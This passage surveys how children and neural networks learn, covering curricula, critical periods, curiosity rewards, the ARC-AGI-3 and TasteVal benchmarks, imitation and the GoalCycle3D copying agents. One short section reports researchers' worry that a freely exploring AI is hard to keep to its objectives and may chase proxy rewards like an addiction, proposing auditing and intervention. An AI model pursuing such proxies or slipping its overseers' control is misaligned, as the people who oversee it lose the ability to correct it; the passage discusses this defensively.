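In a later experiment, networks had to learn for themselves which actors were animate. Treger and Ullman added two frames at the start of each sequence, in which animate actors moved on their own and inanimate ones stayed still. One network first learned to classify the actors from these frames, using 320 examples, and then learned to predict their behaviour almost perfectly from another 640. A network that saw the same kinds of frames but learned only to predict behaviour scored about 60 per cent with 640 examples and 85 per cent with the largest set.

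Besides a better order of lessons, the first network received correct answers about which actors were animate, and the designers had chosen the one concept that determined behaviour in their artificial world. To isolate the effect of order, the designers would need to compare this network with one that learned both tasks at once from the same answers. The experiment does show that teaching a useful intermediate concept can save a lot of data.

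Large models can learn to make such predictions without a separate animacy stage. Treger and Ullman showed similar scenes to 200 adults and eight models that take in images and text. Qwen 3.5 Plus chose the expected outcome in 85 per cent of animate scenes and 88 per cent of inanimate ones, compared with 75 and 81 per cent for the adults. Other models performed less evenly across the two kinds of scene. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 94 per cent on inanimate scenes but only 37 per cent on animate ones.

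### Critical periods in brains and networks

Early experience matters more if a learner becomes harder to change. A critical period is a stretch of development in which some experience has effects it cannot have later. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence from language. People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well. They also tend to keep their first language even if they stop hearing it, whereas young children can lose theirs. Some adults who had been adopted from Korea into French families as children could no longer recognise Korean, although they had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

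One explanation for why some learning gets harder with age is that the brain matures on an inherited timetable. It removes many unused synapses, especially in late childhood and adolescence, and wraps nerve fibres in an insulating layer called myelin. Another explanation is that learning itself makes a network less plastic, or harder to change. In an older type of neural network, each unit has an output *a* between 0 and 1, and changes to its incoming weights are proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor shrinks as learning pushes *a* towards 0 or 1. It falls from 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 to about 0.01 when *a* is 0.99, so the same error changes the weights about 25 times less.

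If learning always had this effect, language models should have critical periods too. Constantinescu and colleagues trained some GPT-2 and RoBERTa networks on German or Finnish and then on English, and others on both languages together, with 600 million words or pieces of words in each language. The networks that started English later ended up as good at it as the others, or better, which is the opposite of the human pattern. When the researchers trained networks on English first and then on another language, the networks quickly forgot almost all their English, unless they kept training on it alongside the new language. Training eight times longer on the first language did not prevent this forgetting.

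The researchers then reduced plasticity deliberately. After the first language, they used a method called elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

error on the second language + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the first language, θᵢ is its current value, and *F*ᵢ estimates how important the weight was for that language. A larger λ makes important weights harder to change. The networks now kept much more of their first language and learned the second less well, as people do. The researchers chose λ to make the two languages about equally good, so the exact balance between them is not evidence about people.

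These results refute the claim that successful learning must produce a critical period, but they are only weak evidence that brain maturation causes the critical period in humans. The networks were much larger than those in which earlier researchers had found a loss of plasticity, so they may have had enough spare capacity to learn a second language. The researchers also restarted the optimiser, which controls the size of weight changes, before training on the second language, and this may have restored some plasticity. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) examined the internal representations of a much smaller network and found that elastic weight consolidation hardly affected them. But they ran each condition once and did not vary when the second language began.

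A developer can restore or reduce a network's plasticity at any time, more freely than anyone can yet change a brain's. Reducing it protects old knowledge but hinders new learning, so it makes sense only when the early knowledge is worth keeping.

### Why human infants are helpless for so long

Foals walk on the day they are born, while human babies usually take about a year. A traditional explanation is that walking upright limits the width of the pelvis, so babies with large heads have to be born before their brains are ready. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) disputes this. It cites a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal, which shows that humans are born relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans of newborns also show many of the networks found in adults.

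Cusack and colleagues propose that infants spend the helpless period learning as a foundation model does in pretraining. Such a model is a large network that developers can later adapt to many tasks. Infants know few words and can do little, so they have few labels or rewards to learn from, but their senses supply plenty of material for self-supervised learning. On this account, the representations they form are not connected to words or actions at first, but once connected, they help infants learn to walk and talk faster.

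This could also explain why limited movement might be useful. A simulated body trained by reinforcement learning to walk has to start again to learn to run. Cusack and colleagues describe a network that avoids this by first learning from watching, without acting, and only later practising particular movements. It then adapts to new tasks more easily.

The theory gives a good reason for infants to learn a lot before they act, but a weaker one for them to be unable to act, since a foal can walk while it is still learning to see. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that human babies may be slow to walk because walking on two legs is difficult, and that macaques develop similar visual representations with a shorter helpless period. O'Doherty describes brain scans of 101 two-month-olds that revealed rich visual categories. This finding supports the idea that representations come before skilled action,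 but it leaves open why infants stay helpless well past that age.

The theory predicts that the method of learning changes from self-supervised learning to learning from labels and rewards, which the view of childhood as a time of exploration does not predict. Researchers could test this by comparing infants' brain activity over the first years of life with activity in networks trained by each method.

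### When order should matter

For an ideal Bayesian learner, order makes no difference to the final result. If two observations *d*₁ and *d*₂ are independent given a hypothesis *h*, then

P(*h* | *d*₁, *d*₂) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*d*₁ | *h*) × P(*d*₂ | *h*),

and swapping the observations leaves the product unchanged. A neural network is different because it does not store its examples. Each one changes the weights slightly, and the next change starts from there, so early examples can lead the network towards a solution that it later has trouble leaving.

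Early examples can harm learning when they fit a wrong rule. Elman's example was a network that must answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Without the case where both inputs are 1, the data also fit the simpler rule "answer 1 if either input is 1". A network that learns this rule first usually cannot correct it when the missing case arrives.

Simple examples should help when a network would otherwise struggle to find a pattern. In a recurrent network, the training signal can shrink at every step back through a sequence. If 80 per cent survives each step, only about 1 per cent is left after 20 steps. Shorter sequences make the connection between related items easier to find. Rohde and Plaut accept that such cases exist but argue that they are rare in language, because the words between two related words usually provide clues. When the full data contain easy patterns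 that lead to the harder ones, shuffled examples should work as well as examples ordered from simple to complex.

An early restriction can also help by removing a shortcut. Texture is often enough to identify the object in a photograph, so a network trained on sharp images from the start may learn little about shape. Lu and colleagues' diet withheld much of the texture until the network had learned to use shape, and the network largely continued to favour shape as the images became clearer. Shuffling the training material has an advantage when later lessons would otherwise overwrite earlier ones, as happened in the networks that stopped training on English.

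## Curiosity and the choice of what to learn next

Children's bodies and parents partly set the order in which they learn things, but children also choose for themselves. A toddler with a box of toys picks one, plays with it for a while and moves on to another, and those choices determine much of what the toddler learns that day. A learner that chooses its own experiences needs a way to judge which are worth its time.

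### Neither too simple nor too complex

Infants can choose what to look at long before they can fetch objects. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old infants up to 42 animations in which a patterned screen repeatedly rose and fell. Sometimes there was a toy behind the screen, and the chance of seeing it varied between animations. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second.

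The researchers used a simple statistical model to measure how surprising each event was. The model counts what has happened so far in an animation and predicts what comes next, and an event's complexity is

complexity = −log₂ P(event | events so far) bits.

Suppose the model starts with a count of one for each outcome. After the toy appears four times in a row, the model gives a fifth appearance a probability of 5/6. Seeing the toy again would then have a complexity of 0.26 bits, and seeing nothing would have a complexity of 2.6 bits.

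Infants were least likely to look away when an event had a probability of roughly 42 per cent (about 1.25 bits). They looked away more often when an event was much more or less predictable. The effect was small, as an event one standard deviation from the average complexity raised the chance of looking away by about 5 per cent. In a second experiment, toys popped out of three different boxes, and the corresponding increase was 43 per cent when the model also included which toy had come just before.

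The drawbridge experiments relied on infants looking longer at surprising events, but this result suggests that they do so only up to a point. The preference for medium complexity also seems to persist with age. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that children stay longest with information of this kind and that adults favour such images. But Kidd and colleagues measured attention, so their experiments do not show that infants learn more from the events they watch longest.

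### A childhood for exploring

Anyone who acts for a reward has to divide their time between exploiting what already works and exploring alternatives. Ordering an unfamiliar dish, for example, risks a disappointing meal but is the only way to find a new favourite. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood lets humans explore first and exploit later. Because adults feed and protect them, children can try things that bring no immediate benefit and use what they discover when they grow up.

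Dupoux and colleagues cite research in which children began exploratory play, or asked for help, when they recognised that they did not understand something. Orangutans also have long childhoods, and *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports that they explored objects most at about two years old and hardly at all by the time they were weaned, between seven and eight and a half. The timing fits Gopnik's argument, but older orangutans may also explore less because they have already handled most of the objects in their forest.

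Engineers sometimes make a program search in the same order. In stochastic optimisation, the program tries changes partly at random and becomes less random as the search goes on. A number *T*, called the temperature, controls the randomness. If option *i* has an estimated value *v*ᵢ, the program can choose it with probability

P(*i*) ∝ e^(*v*ᵢ/*T*).

With two options worth 1 and 0, the program picks the better one 55 per cent of the time at *T* = 5, 73 per cent at *T* = 1 and 98 per cent at *T* = 0.25. Lowering the temperature slowly gives the program time to find good options before it settles on one.

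Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, compared people of different ages with stochastic optimisation algorithms. People's choices became less random between childhood and adulthood. People of different ages also differed in how far they generalised from one reward to similar options and in how strongly uncertain options attracted them. These changes were all rapid in childhood and levelled off in adulthood. According to *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, the decline in randomness allows the young to try many options and settle on the most rewarding ones as they mature.

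The comparison makes Gopnik's idea precise, but a resemblance between two curves can't show why childhood evolved. It also doesn't show that a child who explored less would become a less capable adult.

### Two rewards for curiosity

An engineer can make a machine curious by giving it an intrinsic reward. One option is to reward the learner for being wrong. If *e*ₜ is the error of its prediction at step *t*, the reward is

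*r*ₜ = *e*ₜ.

This sends the learner towards whatever it cannot yet predict. Another option is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in error since the previous step:

*r*ₜ = *e*ₜ₋₁ − *e*ₜ.

The two rewards lead to very different behaviour in front of a television that shows random static. Nobody can learn to predict static, so suppose the error stays at 0.9 however long the learner watches. The prediction-error reward is then 0.9 at every step, which encourages the learner to keep watching for ever, while the learning-progress reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 because the error never falls.

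If there is also a toy next to the television, and the learner's error on the toy halves with each step, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a learner rewarded for error prefers the television from the start. The toy becomes less attractive as the learner understands it better. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, watching static forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while the toy is worth about 1.5. A learner rewarded for progress gets 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 from the toy and nothing from the television. It plays with the toy until little is left to learn, and then it has a reason to look for something else.

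Progress is harder to measure than error, however. The error on real static would fluctuate, and a chance drop from 0.95 to 0.85 would look like progress of 0.1. A designer can smooth out such accidents by comparing averages:

*r*ₜ = (average error over the *k* steps before last) − (average error over the last *k* steps),

where the earlier average covers the *k* steps immediately before the recent ones. But a larger *k* makes the learner slower to notice that an activity has become worthwhile or has stopped being so. The learner also has to try an activity several times before it has any estimate of progress, and it may give up on a skill that takes a lot of practice before any improvement shows.

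The infants in Kidd and colleagues' experiments looked away from the most surprising events, so rewarding error alone does not match what infants do. Rewarding learning progress fits better. However, infants could produce the same pattern without tracking their own improvement if they avoided events that take a lot of effort to process, an explanation that Kidd and colleagues also consider.

Randomness can hold people's attention too. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, 57 people searched an artificial environment for a goal, with no feedback until they found it. They learned to avoid the traps, but they spent more time in a part of the environment where events were random during the second half of the search than during the first. The paper attributes this to novelty. Exploring there may also have been reasonable, since the participants had not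 yet found the goal. Reward also affected their curiosity. In later rounds, they searched for longer when the goal they had already found was worth less money.

### A controller that decides how to learn

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues made curiosity part of a larger design in which System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and a controller called System M switches between them.

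System A can learn to predict the results of actions, which allows System B to plan instead of trying things blindly, and A's prediction errors can serve as B's intrinsic reward. B can turn a camera or pick up an object to get the data that A needs, and its actions produce new data for A even when it is pursuing another goal. Some game-playing programs already combine the two kinds of learning, but people decided in advance how the parts would work together.

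System M would take over such decisions. It receives a small set of signals and opens or closes connections between A, B and a memory of past events, but does not process images or movements itself. Some signals describe the state of learning, such as confidence, novelty or prediction error. Others come from the body, such as a low energy level, or from inborn detectors, such as one that responds to a face looking straight at the learner. During rest, M could disconnect the senses and let A and B learn from replayed memories, much as animals do in sleep.

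The three parts are difficult to start together. A needs the data that B's actions produce, B needs A's representations to act sensibly, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would use the outer loop to solve this problem. Their artificial genome φ sets the starting states of A and B and the rules of M, which stay fixed for the learner's life. People would design only the environments and the fitness function. To make the search easier, the environments would start simple and gradually become more varied and less predictable.

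This is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues thought that fully autonomous learners were probably decades away. A simulated world would have to be realistic enough to teach the learner something useful, yet run faster than real time, because the outer loop has to simulate many lifetimes. Adding companions who can teach makes the simulation even harder to build. The system would also be hard to evaluate, since a test of one skill reveals little about a general learner. They suggested testing each part separately as well as the whole system.

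Dupoux and colleagues also expect such a system to be difficult to control. The more freely a machine explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it. System M's fixed rules should make it easier to inspect than a controller that keeps changing, but Systems A and B would still learn from experiences that no engineer had chosen.

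Internal rewards add a further risk because they are only proxies for what the designer wants. Dupoux and colleagues compare this risk to addiction, in which an animal pursues a signal that no longer benefits it. The noisy television is a harmless example of the same failure, since the learner gets its curiosity reward but learns nothing.

They also raise two concerns about people's relations with such machines. Users may trust a machine too much if it seems to learn like a child. And if its bodily signals work like pain or fear, people will have to consider whether it has moral status.

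### Exploring an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's games for testing exploration. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words and familiar symbols and relied only on core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

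The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is a baseline from people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, so blind trial and error earns little. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in November, also with an adapted setup. Other companies' models have scored nearly as high. ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not separate the two setups, lists 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4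 Carbon and 97.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember during a game. On the standard one, the model keeps only what it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the standard setup and 96.7 per cent on the adapted one. A low score on the standard setup can therefore come from losing track of earlier discoveries as well as from exploring badly.

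On the adapted setup, Astra needed an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected that an AI might need many more actions than a person even when it could solve a game. When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, it built a model of a maze game in stages, starting with a program for finding its way, then adding rules for fighting and later for moving patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

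*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an openly available language model. They test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. This combines observation and action much as Dupoux and colleagues wanted, but without a separate curiosity system. Frieder trained no weights on the test games and gave the agents no learned policy for exploring. The agents scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard.

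These results are strong evidence that a trained model can explore a new game by reasoning about it. They are weaker evidence about how a learner could acquire that ability from its own experience, which the A-B-M design is meant to explain, because Frieder's agents started with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

The games also leave out part of what makes exploration difficult. Every game has a definite way to win, and the rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The player therefore cannot get stuck watching random noise, as in the noisy-television problem.

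### Choosing experiments

Scientific experiments take time and money, and their results are normally noisy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor, and the model uses the agent's report to decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

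Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs,

with both times taken to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4 from 2023. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, rose more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Recent progress has therefore been greater in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good the result is.

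Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher who mistakes noise for improvement has the same problem as a learner whose error on static falls by chance.

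The models also did not invent anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either.

Choosing experiments also gets harder without a supplied measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four problems and gave only a general description of the task. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, since the experts had worked with the scoring function. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problem in every version, so TasteVal tests how a model pursues a question but not whether it can find one worth pursuing.

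### Learning that lasts after deployment

ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal both measure learning within a task. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is meant to be unlike the others, and each TasteVal attempt starts with the same trained model. A high score shows that a model can use what it has just discovered, but not that it will be better at its next task. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this kind of adaptation with that of children, who learn a whole language while already living in the world where they will use it.

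Agents can keep some of what they learn by writing it down. Seth Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it works. Its notes can outlast a single task, like the external memories of the workplace agents described earlier. However, the agent has to find and reread the right note each time. The notes also leave the underlying model unchanged, so they may not help much with a skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising an unfamiliar kind of object.

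At present, a model's experience usually changes its weights only when developers train the model on it. Frieder's system records everything its agents do, which can be used for later training. After six hours, one of the ARC-AGI-3 entries switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning. But Frieder had planned that training, and the agents did not decide when to learn or what to learn from, as System M is supposed to do.

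A model that updated its own weights while in use would also need to avoid the rapid forgetting seen in the language models that stopped training on English. Its developers would have to keep testing its safety for as long as it kept learning, because the model would have changed since the tests they ran before release.

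## How children copy and are taught, and artificial agents that copy

Social learning means learning by observing or interacting with other people, or from things they have produced. Exploring takes time, and often someone nearby already knows the answer. A child who wants to open a lunch box can watch a friend do it instead of trying every catch. Learning from others narrows the search to a few of the many possible actions.

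Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies someone's actions, from emulation, in which the learner reproduces only the result, by any means. The floating peanut task, which separates the two, requires a chimpanzee to get a peanut out of a tube, and it can do so by spitting water into the tube until the peanut floats within reach. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, gave some chimpanzees a full demonstration, while others only saw a person pour water into the tube from a bottle. A chimpanzee that sees only the pouring and then spits water into the tube has emulated, because nobody showed it spitting.

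### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary with three- and four-year-old children. Each watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a box. Some of the person's actions helped and others did nothing. The chimpanzees and children could see which actions were useless when the box was clear, but not when it was opaque.

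When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied all the actions about as much as children did, according to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. When the box was clear, the chimpanzees tended to drop the useless actions, while children kept copying them. Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation.

The chimpanzees may not have imitated the person's movements even with the opaque box. Poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them, so they may have learned only where to poke. But apes can imitate. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes experiments in which apes learned to copy a set of bodily movements on request and then copied new ones, though less accurately than children. Apes and children therefore seem to differ partly in when they imitate.

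Adults over-imitate too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor slid a bolt off the top, poked a stick into the hole beneath it and struck a false ceiling several times, none of which helped. She then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward. She put everything back and walked away so that a real visitor standing nearby could try the box.

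Of 100 visitors who had seen her, 84 performed some or all of the useless actions, compared with 18 of 121 who had not. Children and adults did not differ significantly. The researcher either pushed the bolt or dragged it, and 78 of the 84 visitors who removed the bolt used the method they had seen. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration joined the comparison group, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

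### Why people copy useless actions

One explanation is that people assume the action does something. Suppose a step takes effort *c*, leaving out a necessary step costs *L*, and the learner thinks this step is necessary with probability *q*. Copying it is worthwhile when

*qL* > *c*.

If copying a step takes one second and a failed attempt wastes 100 seconds, the learner should copy any step with more than a 1 per cent chance of mattering. Whiten and colleagues favour a policy of this sort, which they call "copy-all, refine later". The policy makes obvious sense with an opaque box, but it explains copying with a transparent box only if people copy before they have thought about what they can see.

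Another explanation is that children think the useless action is part of the proper way to do things. In several experiments, preschool children protested when a puppet left such actions out, even if the puppet still got the reward. Children may also copy someone to be like them or to get on with them. Even after seeing a quicker method, they will repeat useless actions if the person who showed them the slow one stays in the room.

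The zoo results are evidence against the idea that over-imitation needs social pressure, because the woman was a stranger who taught nothing and left. Whiten and colleagues also argue that one person doing something once gives little sign of a social norm. This argument is less certain, since visitors to a science exhibit might reasonably have thought the poking was part of the game.

In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) propose that both kinds of explanation are right, but at different moments. They suggest that children first copy quickly and without much thought. Once children notice another way, they consider whether to continue, and social motives then matter. To test this, the researchers had five-year-olds watch one adult tear up a second adult's drawing and a third comfort the victim. Either the harmful or the helpful adult then performed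 four useless actions before getting a marble out of a clear box. Later, the other adult showed the direct method.

| Useless actions performed, out of four | Harmful adult showed the slow method | Helpful adult showed the slow method |
|---|---|---|
| After the slow method | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| After the direct method | 0.97 | 1.21 |

Children who saw no demonstration averaged 0.60. As predicted, those who saw one copied even the harmful adult at first. After seeing the direct method, only the children who had learned the slow one from the helpful adult still performed more useless actions than those who had seen no demonstration. But the helpful-adult and harmful-adult groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence that social motives take over is weak. Some of the apparent copying was just play. Half the children who saw no demonstration pushed the box's useless lever, compared with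 57 per cent of those who had seen someone push it. The demonstration had a much clearer effect on a useless button, which 74 per cent of children pressed after seeing it pressed, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not.

### Teaching and trust

Adults often show children things deliberately. In their theory of natural pedagogy, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that human infants inherit biases that make them receptive to this teaching. *Human Nature, Natural Pedagogy, and Evolutionary Causal Essentialism* (Heyes, 2018) describes how these biases are supposed to work. Infants take eye contact, a sing-song voice and prompt responses as signs that an adult means to communicate. They then tend to look where the adult looks, and so learn about the right object. They are also more likely to copy an action from such an adult if they do not understand what it is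 for.

A learner can get more from a demonstration by considering why the teacher chose it. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, call this inferential social learning. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and an expert shows only that a red button turns on a light. If a helpful expert would leave out a second function only one time in ten, the odds are 1 to 0.1 that the toy has a single function, and the child should be 91 per cent sure of it. A stranger who found one function by accident would have found the light half the time if the toy had two, so the odds would be only 1 to 0.5, or 67 per cent. Similarly, real children search a toy less for other functions after a demonstration by a knowledgeable teacher than after one by someone who doesn't know the toy.

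Children make similar judgements when they teach. If only three of a toy's 20 buttons play music, they press all 20 for someone who knows nothing about the toy, because pressing just the three that work might suggest that every button does. They press only those three for someone who already knows that few of the buttons work.

Such inferences go wrong if the teacher is ignorant or dishonest, so learners need to be selective about whom they trust. Gweon and colleagues report that children rate a teacher as less helpful for showing only one of a toy's several functions. Schleihauf and Hoehl cite a study in which 16-month-olds took account of a helpful person's food preferences but ignored a harmful person's. Yet five-year-olds initially copied an adult who had torn up a drawing. Children can evaluate the people they learn from, but evidently don't do so every time they copy.

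### Shared intentionality

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared children with apes for decades, thinks human social learning depends on a more basic ability to form a "we". According to his theory of shared intentionality, as summarised in *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), infants begin at about nine months to understand that they and a partner are pursuing the same goal and attending to the same thing, and that each knows the other is doing so. If the two are looking for a ball and the partner points at a cupboard, the child can work out that the partner wants them to look inside. At about three years, children begin to think of themselves as members of a group with its own way of doing things, and they start to enforce its rules.

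The second step is consistent with the finding that children corrected the puppet, and over-imitation appears at about the same age. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* disputes parts of Tomasello's theory but describes the claim that apes do not over-imitate as probably the theory's most compelling. But children could start enforcing rules at three because they have learned that adults approve, so the timing does not show that the ability is inborn.

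*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that developers who want more human-like AI could benefit from studying the stages by which human agency evolved. The ancestors of humans acquired increasingly complex ways of controlling their own behaviour, and humans then added shared agency, which they coordinate through language. Kovač and colleagues had already built a set of small artificial worlds based on such ideas. In one study, they examined whether an agent that had learned to use a partner's pointing could still do so in a new situation. The partners in these worlds follow scripts, however, so an agent could succeed by treating pointing as a useful signal, without any sense of a shared goal.

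### Inherited abilities or learned ones

Csibra and Gergely regard receptiveness to teaching as a genetic adaptation. Heyes thinks children acquire much of it from other people. She calls mental skills that people learn through culture, including imitation, "cognitive gadgets".

Her review found good signs that infants are born attracted to things that respond to them and prefer high-pitched, emotional speech from birth. But other animals share both traits, so these traits probably evolved for social bonding rather than teaching. Infants also seem to be born with a tendency to follow movement. They could learn to follow eyes in particular because looking where others look often leads to something interesting. It is still unclear whether infants copy puzzling actions more readily from an adult who is communicating with them.

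Over-imitation could be learned in the same way. In experiments from the 1960s onwards, researchers praised children for imitating certain actions, and the children then imitated more, including similar actions that earned no praise. Heyes suggests that evolution may only have made us find responsive people more rewarding. A baby copies an adult, the pleased adult smiles, and the baby becomes more likely to copy again. Children would then inherit something simpler than a drive to conform. However, the experiments show only that praise can increase imitation, not that children need praise to imitate.

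The same dispute arises over the rules people use to decide whom to copy, such as following the majority or the most successful person. Researchers have described at least 26 such rules, and theories usually treat them as fixed. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that people can acquire them by ordinary reward learning. In their model, someone deciding whether to hunt rabbits estimates the value as

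*Q* = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂,

where *s*₁ describes the rabbit, *s*₂ describes how many other people are hunting rabbits, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ record how well each feature has predicted reward. If following the crowd usually pays, *w*₂ rises, and the hunter will tend to follow crowds in other situations too. If it usually fails, *w*₂ becomes negative and the hunter avoids them.

Six experiments had 1,941 participants in total. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two colours while seeing what others had chosen. For some, the majority's colour usually paid better, and for the rest the minority's did. When they then chose between two new colours, 92 per cent of the people for whom the majority had been right followed it on their first choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where people saw other players' earnings instead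 of their choices. The effect also carried over to a different task, estimating the number of items on a screen, in which people who had learned that the majority was usually right moved their estimates further towards another person's.

Another experiment tested whether people learn about others and about objects in the same way. If a single error signal adjusts the weights people give to others' choices and to colour, they should learn less about a winning colour when others' choices also predict the win. Participants did form a weaker preference for the winning colour in that case. Simulated learners using the model came to copy majorities, high earners, older individuals and generally successful ones, depending on their surroundings.

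This is strong evidence that people adjust whom they copy, but it does not show that they start with no preference. Participants learned to follow the majority more reliably than they learned to avoid it, which suggests that they already had some tendency to follow it. They could have inherited that tendency or learned it beforehand.

Which copying strategy works best also depends on the learners' abilities. In *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers who had to learn which mushrooms were edible. Selection favoured copying the most successful individual when foragers could perceive few of a mushroom's features, and copying the majority when they could perceive more.

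### Training on demonstrations and learning to copy

Engineers usually make a machine copy by training it on demonstrations. In the simplest version, a network sees many situations *s* together with the action *a* that an expert took in each, and training adjusts its weights θ to make

Σ log P(*a* | *s*, θ)

as large as possible. Training a language model on human text has the same form, with the preceding words as the situation and the next word as the action. The copying takes place during training, so a network that has learned one route from an expert does not thereby become able to learn another by watching.

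A child can copy a new action on a puzzle box after seeing it once. To build a machine that can do this, engineers have to train the ability to copy, so that the network can later use a new demonstration without any change to its weights. This is a case of learning to learn, in which the outer loop trains the network and the inner loop is the network watching someone and remembering what they did.

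### The GoalCycle3D agents

A team at DeepMind built such a learner. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, created GoalCycle3D, a simulated world of hills and obstacles in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, again and again. Each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. With *n* spheres, there are (*n* − 1)! possible circuits. The correct circuit earns points in either direction, so a random guess succeeds with probability

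2/(*n* − 1)!,

or one in three with four spheres and one in 12 with five. An agent can find the order by trial and error or by following an expert, a scripted character that knows it. The agent receives no information about the expert's actions and has to learn from how the expert moves.

The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on its own score, without rewarding it for copying. They then removed parts of the training to find out which were necessary.

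| Ingredient | Purpose | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Shows the correct order | The agent solves almost none of the task |
| Memory | Retains earlier events | The agent solves almost none of the task |
| Attention loss | Trains the network to predict where the expert is | The agent solves almost none of the task |
| Expert dropout | Hides the expert for part of the time | The agent follows but cannot continue alone |
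| Varied worlds | Stop the agent from memorising one route | The agent hardly learns in complex worlds |

The programme also added larger worlds or more obstacles when the agent copied well and removed them when it struggled. This resembles the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children learn best from tasks they can manage only with help.

To measure copying, the researchers compared the agent's score when the expert stayed throughout (*A*_full), left halfway (*A*_half) or never appeared (*A*_solo). With *E* as the expert's own score, their measure was

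*CT* = ½(*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½(*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*.

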